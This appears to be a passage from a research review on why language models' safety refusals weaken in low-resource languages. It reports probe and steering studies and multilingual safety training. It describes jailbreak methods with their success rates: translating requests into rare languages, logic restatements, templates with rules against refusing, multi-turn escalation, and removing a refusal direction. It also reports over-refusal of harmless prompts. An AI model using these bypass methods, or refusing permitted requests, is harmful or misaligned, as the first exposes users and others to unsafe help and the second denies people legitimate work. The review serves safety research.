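Ifebi and colleagues also checked the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, for signs that the models had detected the harm. For each language, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses only these activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

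In tiers 1 to 3, the probes scored at least 0.85 from the early layers onward. In Yoruba and Zulu, they fell close to chance in the late layers. Ifebi and colleagues infer that in tier 3 the model represents the harm but the signal is too weak to trigger refusal, while in tier 4, which has the rarest languages, the representation itself breaks down. If they are right, the tier 3 failures fit a shortage of safety data and the tier 4 failures fit a shortage of pretraining data, so which shortage explains the failures would depend on the tier. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that failures in low-resource languages are generally of the tier 3 kind.

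To explain the weak signal, they measured the angle between the direction in activation space that separates harmful from harmless prompts in each language and the corresponding direction in English. The angle was 40 to 65 degrees for tier 1 languages and 85 to 90 degrees for tier 4. They conclude that harmful content in rare languages barely shifts the model's activations along the direction that produces refusal in English, so the refusal mechanism is intact but does not activate.

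These measurements are suggestive but have other possible explanations. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so the tier 4 angles may mean only that the probes found no reliable direction there. A probe can also succeed by detecting words, since each harmful prompt differs from its harmless counterpart mainly in one phrase. The correlation between the harm signal and the refusal signal also varied by model, at −0.79 for Aya, −0.68 for Llama and +0.53 for Qwen. Ifebi and colleagues did not test whether altering the activations changes refusal, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

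### Adversarial prompts

If weak comprehension protects a model, the protection should be greatest when an attack requires the model to follow complicated instructions. Atil and colleagues in effect tested this in ten languages and six models by comparing plain requests with two attacks, one restating the request in formal logic and one adding rules against refusing. The table averages their HarmBench results over four high-resource languages (English, Spanish, German and Chinese) and three low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Telugu). Each cell gives the percentage of unsafe answers for the high-resource group, then the low-resource group.

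| Model | Plain request | Logic attack | Rules against refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14 / 36 | 70 / 27 | 95 / 72 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4 / 30 | 54 / 39 | 97 / 81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 / 50 | 65 / 38 | 93 / 71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 / 40 | 60 / 43 | 43 / 85 |
| GPT-4o | 4 / 6 | 56 / 60 | 21 / 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 / 3 | 8 / 15 | 23 / 26 |

On the three smaller models, high-resource languages were safer under plain requests but more vulnerable to both attacks. Atil and colleagues suggest that models follow an attack better in languages they are good at, and their figures for general ability support this. On a multiple-choice exam where guessing would score about 25 percent, the three smaller models scored between 35 and 40 percent in Swahili. Llama 70B scored 59 percent, GPT-4o 73 percent and Claude 75 percent, and on those models the pattern was partly or wholly absent. The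 reversal therefore seems to depend on a model being weak in the rarer languages. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues overlook the reversal and cite the study as evidence that low-resource languages are more vulnerable to attacks.

An earlier result from Deng and colleagues fits the same explanation. When they combined translated requests with an English attack template, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers about 80 percent of the time at every resource level. Translating the template as well lowered the average rate from 80.9 to 58.7 percent, with the largest drop in low-resource languages.

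*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) found a similar contrast in seven commercial models. When requests were simply translated, only DeepSeek gave harmful responses more than 10 percent of the time, reaching 17.4 percent in Zulu. Language significantly affected how often the models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies, but not how often they gave harmful ones, although a test with 47 requests could easily have missed a modest effect. In conversations that led up to a harmful request over several turns, attacks succeeded least often in the rarest languages. The average success rate was 73 percent in English, 69 percent in Afrikaans, 62 percent in Swahili, 49 percent in Zulu and 46 percent in Xhosa.

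When native speakers corrected the translations and adapted to the models' replies, success rates rose by about 12 percentage points in Zulu and Xhosa. They also rose by 15 points in English, so better translation may not be the main reason for the increase. Afrikaans and Swahili each make up 0.0095 percent of Common Crawl, yet the native speakers succeeded 89 percent of the time in Afrikaans and 63 percent in Swahili. Transfer from Dutch and English, which are related to Afrikaans, may explain the difference.

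## Whether the model recognizes harm it does not refuse

When a model gives harmful help in Zulu that it would refuse in English, it may have failed to register the harm, or it may have registered the harm and answered anyway. The unsafe answer looks the same either way. In the formula c(1 − r) for the share of unsafe answers, r is the chance that a model refuses a harmful request it understands. Leaving aside refusals given for other reasons, r is the product of two chances:

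r = d × k,

where d is the chance that the model registers the harm and k is the chance that it then refuses. A refusal rate of 40 percent could come from a model that notices every harmful request and refuses two-fifths of them, or from one that notices two-fifths and refuses them all.

Only a low k fits the claim that understanding carries over to unfamiliar inputs while refusal does not, because knowing that a request is dangerous is part of understanding it. If d is low, the model understands the request well enough to answer it but misses the danger, so its understanding has not fully transferred. Researchers cannot separate d from k by behaviour alone, so they look for signs of recognition in the model's activations, as Ifebi and colleagues did with their probes.

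### A synthetic language with a known gap

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, trained small models on an artificial language, so they knew exactly how familiar every input was. Each input has two task tokens and 15 to 25 text tokens. A task token acts as a verb such as "design", and the text acts as an object such as "bicycle" or "bomb". Each of the 12 possible task tokens stands for a rule that replaces every symbol with another, and the correct output is the result of applying both rules to the text.

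A task token and a text can be unsafe together, but neither is unsafe by itself. The researchers divided the text into two groups by the branch of the grammar that produced it. Of the ten task tokens used in safety training, eight are safe and two are unsafe with text from one group, while two are safe and eight are unsafe with text from the other.

The models, with about three million parameters each, first learned the grammar and all 12 task tokens. Safety training then taught them to answer unsafe inputs with a row of identical "null" tokens, which represented a refusal. Two of the task tokens were common in pretraining but absent from the safety data, though each stood for the same rule as one of the other ten.

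The table shows how often the models refused unsafe inputs made from covered tokens, and how accurately they carried out unsafe inputs that included one left-out task token. The ranges cover two learning rates.

| Safety training method | Refused, covered tokens | Carried out, one left-out token |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.8–100% | 100% |
| Preference tuning | 99.6–100% | 93.6–96.1% |
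| Unlearning, which also trains against the unsafe answer | 99.9% | 92.3–98.5% |

Refusal barely extended to the left-out tokens, although pretraining had given the models ample opportunity to learn that the twins were equivalent. The same results also include the models' accuracy in carrying out ordinary unsafe inputs, which ranges from 5.0 to 72.8 percent. That range is incompatible with near-perfect refusal of the same inputs, so the two measures probably come from different tests. Even compared with this higher baseline, a left-out token raised success by at least 27 percentage points.

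Jain and colleagues then averaged each layer's activations for safe inputs and for unsafe ones, and measured which average a new input was closer to. Safety training had pulled the two groups apart, but the activations for successful attacks, including those with left-out tokens, resembled those for safe inputs. The changes that safety training had made to the model's parameters strongly affected ordinary unsafe inputs but barely affected these attacks. The analysis covers only successful attacks, but nearly all attacks with left-out tokens succeeded, so this selection matters little for them.

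This looks like a failure to recognize harm, but experiments in the synthetic language cannot distinguish that from recognizing harm and not refusing. The pretraining data does not mark any combination as unsafe, so the models could learn what was unsafe only from the examples that taught them to refuse. A real model is pretrained on text about crime, poison and injury, and could learn what is harmful before it learns to refuse.

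There is some evidence that real models recognize harm they do not refuse. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of base models and chat models from five families. Using activations from after the first few layers, the classifiers distinguished malicious prompts from normal ones with over 95 percent accuracy, and did about as well on base models as on chat models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that moral distinctions arise in pretraining and that later training selectively rearranges them.

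However, the classifiers may have relied on something simpler than harm, such as writing style. The malicious prompts came from public test sets, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so the two groups probably differed in style. Accuracy was already close to 80 percent after the first layer, where a model does little more than combine nearby words. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) uses a different measure and reports almost no harm signal in the early layers of three models across eight languages.

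### Computing a harmfulness direction

Most of the work on languages uses a simpler tool than a trained classifier. For each token, each layer of a model produces an activation, a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers choose a layer and a token, usually the last one, and average the activations over a set of harmful prompts and over a set of harmless prompts. If h(x) is the activation for prompt x, the two averages are

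μ_H = (1/n_H) Σ h(x), summed over the n_H harmful prompts,

μ_N = (1/n_N) Σ h(x), summed over the n_N harmless prompts.

The harmfulness direction is the difference between them, scaled to a length of 1:

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖.

A new prompt's harmfulness score is s(x) = h(x) · v, which measures how far its activation lies along this direction. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with harmful prompts averaging (3, 4) and harmless ones (0, 0). The difference between the averages has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with activation (2, 1) would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, closer to the harmless average of 0 than to the harmful average of 5.

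Researchers can also change the activation while the model is running. Subtracting s(x)v removes the direction and sets the score to zero, and adding λv raises the score by λ. Researchers can use the score to check whether the activations contain a signal correlated with harm, and then use these interventions to test whether changing that signal changes the response.

### A shared direction and weak separation

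Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, computed such directions in 14 languages. They took harmful instructions from AdvBench and two similar datasets, and harmless everyday instructions from Alpaca, and translated them all with Google Translate. They call these refusal directions, partly because they discarded harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse.

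Removing the English refusal direction made models answer far more harmful prompts in every language. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction also worked, raising compliance to near or above 90 percent in the languages where the models normally refuse. The directions for different languages were also roughly parallel. Refusal therefore seems to depend on a mechanism that languages share, which doesn't explain why models so often fail to refuse in Yoruba.

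Wang and colleagues blame missed refusals on weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts. The two form distinct clusters in English, but the clusters are less distinct in other languages, and the harmful prompts that the model answers lie between them. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group and ranges from −1 to 1. Each cell in the table gives the silhouette score, followed by the percentage of harmful prompts that the model answered.

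| Model | English | German | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 / 1.9% | 0.22 / 3.5% | 0.32 / 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 / 9.6% | 0.24 / 13.5% | 0.29 / 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 / 0.4% | 0.29 / 1.4% | 0.23 / 56.6% |

Only Gemma's figures fit the explanation. On Llama and Qwen, the groups are better separated in Yoruba than in German, yet the models answered far more harmful prompts in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues reply that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact cluster, which raises the silhouette score even when the two clusters are close together. If they are right, the score is a poor test of their original explanation.

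### Harmful prompts that score too low

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) extended the same data to 23 languages and reached a different conclusion. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl and tested the same three models. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts the models refused.

| Share of Common Crawl | Languages | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Average |
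|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 10 | 85.6 | 94.5 | 83.5 | 87.9 |
| 0.1–1% | 7 | 74.4 | 92.5 | 69.8 | 78.9 |
| Below 0.1% | 6 | 28.8 | 70.3 | 32.5 | 43.9 |

Aziz and colleagues computed one direction from the ten high-resource languages together and used it to score prompts in all 23 languages. They measured separation by AUC, the ranking measure that Ifebi and colleagues used for their probes. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, including some in which the model refused less than a quarter of harmful prompts. Removing the direction cut refusal in high-resource languages to nearly zero on Qwen and to below 15 percent on the other two models, so the direction that separates the prompts also affects refusal.

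Aziz and colleagues found that scores shifted downward in low-resource languages on all three models. Suppose that harmful English prompts score around 10, harmless ones score around 2, and the model refuses anything above 6. If harmful Amharic prompts score around 5 and harmless ones around 0, the direction still separates the two groups perfectly, but the model refuses none of the harmful prompts. Adding the direction restored refusal in many low-resource settings, though it took a larger amount than in high-resource languages.

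They then tried to correct for the shift without retraining the models. They trained a classifier on activations from the high-resource languages, using ten related directions instead of one, and set its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. When the classifier flagged a prompt, they added the harmfulness direction as the model responded; otherwise, they removed it. The table compares this with CAST and AdaSteer, two earlier methods of steering activations, which they adapted to use the same data. The figures are averages over the six low-resource languages and three models.

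| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| Recalibrated classifier | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

The gain of about 20 points over no intervention is more meaningful than the comparison with the two rival methods, because neither of them improved on the unmodified models. The results for Llama support the idea of a shift. Setting the threshold only from high-resource languages lowered Llama's difference from 26.6 to 19.0 points, and adding the target-language examples raised it to 41.5.

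A few dozen examples restored this much refusal without any change to the parameters, so the models must already have had some information that distinguished the harmful prompts. This favours a low k. The study cannot show whether a shortage of refusals in the safety data caused it, because there were no counts of refusals by language for any of the three models.

A lower score could also mean weaker recognition. If harmful and harmless scores fall by the same amount, the model still separates the two as well as before, and only the threshold is wrong. If harmful scores fall further, the gap narrows and the model distinguishes the two less clearly. Aziz and colleagues describe the drop as clearest for harmful prompts in the lowest tier, which suggests that the gap narrows. In that case, the downward shift they report and the weak separation Wang and colleagues report may partly be the same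 effect, and the distinction between failed recognition and failed refusal becomes a matter of degree.

### Prompts that stay unrefused

Adding the direction often failed to produce a refusal, which suggests that a weak harm signal was not the only problem. On Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged 68 percent of the harmful prompts that the model still did not refuse after the intervention. The figure was 50 percent on Llama and only 6 percent on Gemma, where nearly all the remaining failures were prompts the classifier had missed. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6 percent of harmful prompts for Qwen. Prompts that were flagged and received the added direction but still drew no refusal made up 52.1 percent of all harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues saw something similar on Gemma, where adding the English direction cut compliance to zero in most languages but only from 58 to 28 percent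 in Yoruba.

Recognizing harm may fail to trigger a refusal in these languages, or the models may be unable to write a recognizable refusal in them. Aziz and colleagues' automatic judge counted garbled, irrelevant and wrong-language replies as non-refusals, and such replies may well be common. On a translated four-option exam, where guessing would score 25 percent, the three models scored between 23.0 and 34.5 percent in the four low-resource languages the exam covered. Qwen scored 26.2 percent in Amharic.

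*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* used a judge that labelled answers only as harmful or not harmful, so unusable text counted as safe. An audit examined 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that the judge had labelled non-harmful, all from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It classed 40.0 percent as genuine refusals and 51.5 percent as deflections about language or failures to produce usable text. Such replies inflate the measured safety rate in this study, whereas in another study they inflate the measured rate of failure to refuse.

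Even the choice of judge makes a large difference. Aziz and colleagues reused the Yoruba prompts from the earlier study, and their judge classified 66.6 percent of Gemma's replies as refusals. Wang and colleagues translated Gemma's replies into English and ran them through WildGuard, which classified 56.6 percent as compliant.

Qwen's behaviour gives little sign that it distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts in its weakest languages. It refused 4.4 percent of harmful prompts and 5.4 percent of harmless ones in Amharic, and 43.5 and 39.8 percent respectively in Yoruba. A refusal threshold that is too high for Amharic and too low for Yoruba could produce these figures, but so could a failure to recognize harm. Aziz and colleagues accept that some languages may need better representations, not just a new threshold. Ifebi and colleagues' weak probe results for Yoruba and Zulu also suggest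 that better representations may be needed.

Before any intervention, the models refused only 6.0 to 16.2 percent of Indonesian prompts from IndoSafety, a benchmark with locally written questions and several regional languages. The classifier missed only about 5 percent, yet with the direction added, Qwen still did not refuse 27.9 percent and Llama did not refuse 37.8 percent. Many of the prompts concern subtler harms, such as leaks of private information, so the low refusal rates may be due more to topic than to language.

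### What a decodable signal proves

A high AUC shows that the activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ consistently, but not that the model uses the difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain leftover information that later calculations never use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from image models that count objects. Probes could predict the count from certain activations in the final layer, but altering those activations did not affect the answer. Altering some middle-layer activations did change the answer, although probes found little information about the count there.

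Aziz and colleagues' interventions partly answer this objection, since removing and adding their direction changed how often the models refused. But a direction could influence refusal and still separate Amharic prompts by something other than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish AdvBench from Alpaca, two of the sources of the multilingual data. The probes were at least 99 percent accurate on the original AdvBench prompts. When the researchers replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something innocent, such as "bread" for "bomb", the probes still classified 74 to 79 percent of the altered prompts as harmful. When the researchers then reworded the altered prompts in a different style, the probes classified 83 to almost 100 percent of them correctly.

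The probes had therefore learned a good deal about how AdvBench prompts are phrased. Translation would carry much of that phrasing into every language, so an AUC of 0.85 in Khmer may partly reflect the difference between AdvBench and Alpaca. The tests on other benchmarks do not rule this out, because Aziz and colleagues took their harmful prompts from new sources but still took the harmless ones from Alpaca.

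In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. According to the team's own summary, which has the same title, the harmfulness signal is clearest at the last token of the user's instruction. The refusal signal appears at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that a chat system adds. At that later position, harmful prompts that the model accepts cluster with harmless ones.

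To check that the directions differ in meaning, Zhao and colleagues gave the model a harmless instruction followed by a question about whether the instruction could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

Wang and colleagues took their directions from the formatting tokens. If Zhao and colleagues are right, the weak separation there may show only that the model was not about to refuse, so it would describe the failure rather than cause it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured something that comes after recognition. Aziz and colleagues also used the final token, with almost the same formula and data, so what one team calls a harmfulness direction may be largely what the other calls a refusal direction.

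Kompella and Mahajan (2026) avoid several of these problems in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*. They studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the main Indian languages, using 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a closely matched harmless one. In a middle layer, the harmfulness directions for English and five Indian languages were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 between English and the others. The internal change that accompanied a refusal was almost at right angles to those harmfulness directions.

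Adding the harmfulness direction once did not change the output, but adding it for every new token made the model refuse 65 percent of the harmful prompts it had previously answered. It made the model refuse only 4 percent of the harmless prompts, and a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13 percent of those harmful prompts. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap between languages does not come from a failure to detect harm.

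Their measurements suggest that detection is still weaker outside English. The distance between the harmful and harmless averages was 37.4 in English and between 22 and 25 in the Indian languages. Even so, this is the best evidence here that a model can detect harm without refusing, though it comes from languages the model was designed to understand. For languages such as Amharic and Yoruba, where the models scored barely above chance on an exam, it remains at least as plausible that they failed to recognize the harm.

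## When refusal does carry over to unseen languages and formats

Some recent models refuse harmful requests about as reliably in dozens of other languages as in English, so refusal does not generalize less broadly than ability for every model and language. The broadest evidence comes from MSafeTemp, the dataset on which Olmo 3.1 32B often failed when prompts were translated. Neuwinger and colleagues, who built the dataset, gave the same prompts to other open models, and several did far better than Olmo.

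### Matched prompts in 60 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues had a model translate only the harmless frame of each request, partly because safety-trained models often refuse to translate harmful text. The model also wrote two paraphrases of each frame. Each of the three versions got up to five harmful fillings, so each request produced at most 15 harmful prompts per language. The same frames also got innocent fillings, and a second model checked the results.

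They used the HarmBench prompts, in 60 languages including English, only for testing. They also expanded 2,500 prompts from WildGuardMix into 44 languages, trained models on versions of 2,000 of them, and kept the other 500 as a second test. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests that got an unsafe answer, in the original English and on average after translation. It also shows the percentage of harmless counterparts that each model refused.

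| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, translated | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 25.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |

Qwen's result is the best evidence that refusal need not lag behind ability. The model gave almost no unsafe answers after translation and refused few of the harmless counterparts, so it was not simply refusing every foreign-language prompt. On the second test, it refused more harmless prompts (17.0 percent) but still gave unsafe answers to only 0.3 percent of translated requests. However, Qwen's developers may have trained it on refusals in many of these languages. If they did, its refusals extended only to languages covered by that training, and the result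 is weak evidence of generalization.

GPT-OSS gave equally few unsafe answers but refused almost a third of the harmless prompts, and 45.1 percent of the harmless prompts in the second test. Some of these refusals may be defensible, since human raters disagreed with about a third of the "harmless" labels.

Llama 3.3 70B was less safe in English than in translation, the opposite of what the argument predicts. However, the English requests have their original wording, while the translated ones have new fillings, which may be milder. New fillings do not explain the gap for the smaller Olmo 3 7B, which gave unsafe answers to 1.3 percent of refilled English prompts and to 21.5 percent on average across languages.

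Neuwinger and colleagues also filled the gaps in their prompts with local groups, institutions and events, whose names are presumably rarer in both kinds of training data. With the wording held fixed, Olmo 3.1 32B gave unsafe answers to 14.0 percent of prompts with generic fillings and 13.3 percent of those with local ones. But the fillings affected which requests succeeded, since fewer than half of those that succeeded with at least one kind of filling succeeded with both.

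A model whose refusals carry over to new languages may still give unsafe answers in a new format. Apertus v1.5 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.8 percent of the localized requests, but to 24.6 percent of such requests inside publicly known jailbreak templates. The templates also cut its refusals of harmless prompts from 25.1 to 8.7 percent, so they seem to have weakened refusal in general. Qwen3.5 27B gave unsafe answers to less than 0.1 percent of requests in the same templates, but it refused 31.1 percent of the harmless prompts inside them.

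### Languages left out of the training data

Neuwinger and colleagues tested generalization by choosing the languages of the safety data they added. They fine-tuned three chat models on a mixture in which about 9 percent of the examples were refusals of harmful prompts, another 9 percent were answers to harmless ones, and the rest were general instructions. They filtered the general instructions to remove everything derived from WildGuardMix and every reply that opened with a refusal. They trained Olmo and Llama on a sample of 400,000 examples, which included fewer than a thousand refusals per language. They then preference-tuned the models on responses the models had generated themselves.

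The safety examples covered 43 of the 59 non-English test languages and left out 16. Each table cell gives the percentage before and after both stages of training. The last two columns show over-refusal, averaged over languages, and the share of school mathematics problems solved.

| Model | Unsafe, 43 trained languages | Unsafe, 16 left out | Harmless refused | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
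| Apertus 8B | 10.2 / 1.1 | 11.0 / 2.3 | 10.3 / 6.3 | 63.3 / 51.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 / 2.0 | 16.0 / 2.1 | 4.5 / 5.3 | 84.0 / 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 / 2.8 | 15.1 / 3.3 | 2.7 / 19.8 | 83.0 / 76.2 |

In the 16 languages left out of training, unsafe answers fell by 78 to 87 percent, nearly as much as in the trained languages. Some of the 16 have close relatives in the training data, as Bosnian does in Croatian and Serbian. Basque is a harder test because it has no known living relatives, yet its rate of unsafe answers fell from 29.2 to 1.5 percent on Llama and from 15.0 to 4.0 percent on Olmo. Transfer to Hausa was weaker, with 3.6 to 6.9 percent of answers still unsafe after training.

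Greater caution in general could produce the same improvement. That is unlikely to explain the results for Llama, which refused hardly any more harmless prompts than before, or for Apertus, which refused fewer, but it may explain part of the change in Olmo. Across all the test languages, Olmo's unsafe answers fell from 21.5 to 2.9 percent, but its over-refusal rose from 2.7 to 19.8 percent. In English, over-refusal stayed at about 10 percent. Before training, Olmo refused both harmful and harmless prompts less readily in other languages than in English. Afterwards it refused harmless prompts more readily in other languages than in English, as if the training had lowered the threshold for refusal there too far.

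Fine-tuning alone raised Olmo's over-refusal rate to 28.4 percent, and preference tuning then reversed part of the increase. In 91 percent of the preference pairs for Apertus, a helpful answer to a harmless prompt was preferred over a refusal, and the pairs for Olmo were probably similar. In a check on Apertus and Llama, most of the over-refusal that fine-tuning added consisted of partial or hedged refusals. All three models had a large loss in mathematics, and Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the quality of the general instruction data may be the cause.

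Before the extra training, Olmo gave unsafe answers to 8.5 percent of requests in French and 10.2 percent in Chinese. The rate was between 33 and 39 percent in Czech, Slovak, Arabic and Korean, but only between 5 and 7 percent in Amharic, Armenian and Georgian. The formula c(1 − r) predicts this rise and fall if refusal weakens first and comprehension then fails as well. Olmo's pretraining data was filtered to English, so the data probably contained very little Amharic.

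After training on Amharic data, Olmo's rate of unsafe answers in Amharic rose from 5.8 to 23.1 percent. The data included both refusals and answers to harmless prompts in Amharic, so Olmo may have learned to respond in the language faster than it learned what to refuse. For Apertus, which had been pretrained on far more languages, the same data cut the rate of unsafe answers in Amharic from 31.8 to 1.3 percent.

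### Training on English alone

Neuwinger and colleagues trained on 44 languages at once, so their results do not show how far training on English refusals alone would have carried over to other languages. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested this with 12 European languages. They started with two Llama 3.1 models in which other developers had largely disabled refusal by removing a refusal direction from the parameters. They then used preference tuning to restore refusal, with 2,889 harmful prompts per language, each paired with a preferred refusal and a rejected unsafe answer.

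The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that got a harmful response. The six higher-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the six lower-resource ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training languages | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
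| None | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six higher-resource | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Training on English refusals removed most of the harmful responses in every language. However, the larger model's rate of harmful responses was still 19.8 percent in Slovenian and 13.5 percent in Slovak, and Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training does not ensure safety in other languages. Training on all twelve languages did much better on that model, but it also used 12 times as many examples, so the extra data may explain part of the advantage.

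The smaller model complicates their conclusion, because English-only training made it safer in the lower-resource languages than training on all twelve did, possibly because it often stopped replying in the user's language. After English-only training, the share of replies in the right language dropped by nearly 40 percent in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. If the model switched to English, it could use the refusals it had just learned. The 70B model almost always replied in the language of the question.

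Separate training runs on the 8B model, each with a single language, show that transfer also depends on direction. A model trained on English refusals gave harmful responses to 6.2 percent of Latvian prompts, while one trained on Latvian refusals did so for 35.0 percent of English prompts. Both runs used the same number of examples, so the amount of safety data would not predict the difference. The model probably learned more from the English examples because it knew English far better. Transfer was also stronger between related languages, such as Polish and Czech.

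*One Anchor for All* (2026), a study of models that process both text and images, identifies neurons that contribute to safety in several languages and updates only those neurons, using English safety data. Safety also improved in languages outside the training data, which the study attributes to a shared representation of harm. However, finding the shared neurons required data in more than one language, so the method as a whole does not rely on English alone.

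Refusal may have spread easily in the European experiment because the starting models had already learned to refuse. Removing one direction does not necessarily erase everything a model learned in safety training, so the new examples may have restored old behaviour. Neuwinger and colleagues also tested a public Llama 8B model trained on the European data, using Deng and colleagues' translated requests. Its rate of unsafe answers was at most 0.1 percent in every resource group, even though most of the test languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Thai, were absent from the European data. But that data contains no harmless prompts with ordinary answers, so the model may have learned to refuse too much. The European study's tests of exam scores and fluency would not detect this.

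### When safety examples make a model less safe

Adding safety examples in more languages can also make a model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, then trained smaller models to imitate them. o1-mini seemed a good teacher because it gave unsafe answers to the requests from Deng and colleagues only 3.1 percent of the time.

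All three students gave more unsafe answers after training. The rate rose from 5.0 to 21.6 percent for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.7 to 8.3 percent for Qwen3 8B. Llama 3 8B's rate went from 12.5 to 13.9 percent, an increase that repeated runs did not confirm, but the model also gave fewer safe responses and more invalid ones. Llama improved by two or three points in both Swahili and Javanese, which the training set lacked, while Gemma became much less safe across the low-resource group.

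Many of the training examples were not clear refusals. Zhang and colleagues used a model to sort o1-mini's responses, and it labelled 57.2 percent as simple refusals and 33.1 percent as "boundary" responses, such as careful discussions of controversial history or of role-play scenarios. The choice of prompts contributed to this. One of the 14 prompt categories tests commonsense about safety, according to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), which uses the same prompts. When Zhang and colleagues removed the boundary responses, the loss of safety shrank or reversed, depending on the model.

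Forgetting is another likely cause, and Zhang and colleagues consider it the most important. The student models trained only on o1-mini's responses, with no general instruction data to preserve their existing abilities. All three also lost between 4 and 8 points on school mathematics. Comparing them with students trained on an equal amount of ordinary conversation would show how much damage any narrow fine-tuning does.

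The experiment suggests that counting prompts is a poor way to measure safety-data novelty. Each training language, including Arabic, gained about 2,800 safety examples, yet Gemma's rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.6 to 24.2 percent in the group containing Arabic, Korean and Thai. MSafeTemp, by contrast, paired harmful prompts with refusals and closely matched harmless prompts with answers, which made the boundary between what to refuse and what to answer clearer.

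### Reasoning from written rules

OpenAI developed deliberative alignment, the method it used to train o1, because a model may infer the wrong rule from examples and because earlier models had no time to think about difficult cases before answering.

The method starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. Developers give it safety prompts along with the relevant rules and collect responses whose reasoning refers to those rules. They then delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining prompts and responses, so it has to learn the rules well enough to recall them when they aren't provided. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model with access to the rules to score its responses.

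If this works as intended, the safety data would not need to cover every language or format, as long as the model translates or decodes the request correctly and checks it against the rules.

OpenAI found that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless prompts, so the gain did not come from caution alone. But o1 was also a more capable model, so comparing the two finished products doesn't show how much of the gain came from deliberative alignment. GPT-OSS, which also reasons about safety before replying, had a low rate of unsafe answers on MSafeTemp's translated prompts. This is consistent with such reasoning helping, but GPT-OSS also had a high rate of refusing harmless prompts, which does not suggest careful judgement.

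A model does not seem to need to write out its reasoning before replying for refusal to carry over. In a smaller test, Neuwinger and colleagues switched off reasoning in Qwen3.5 9B, and it still gave unsafe answers to only 2.0 percent of translated prompts. Three models of similar size, from the Apertus, Olmo and Llama families, had rates between 11.0 and 15.6 percent. Qwen's safety training may still have involved reasoning.

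Sound reasoning does not guarantee a safe reply either. *ACTR* (2026), a study of reasoning models in several languages, notes that a model may reach a safe judgement in its reasoning and then give an answer that contradicts it. The study proposes training the link between judgement and answer, since rewarding only the final answer does not ensure that the model uses its judgement.

### Alignment data before post-training

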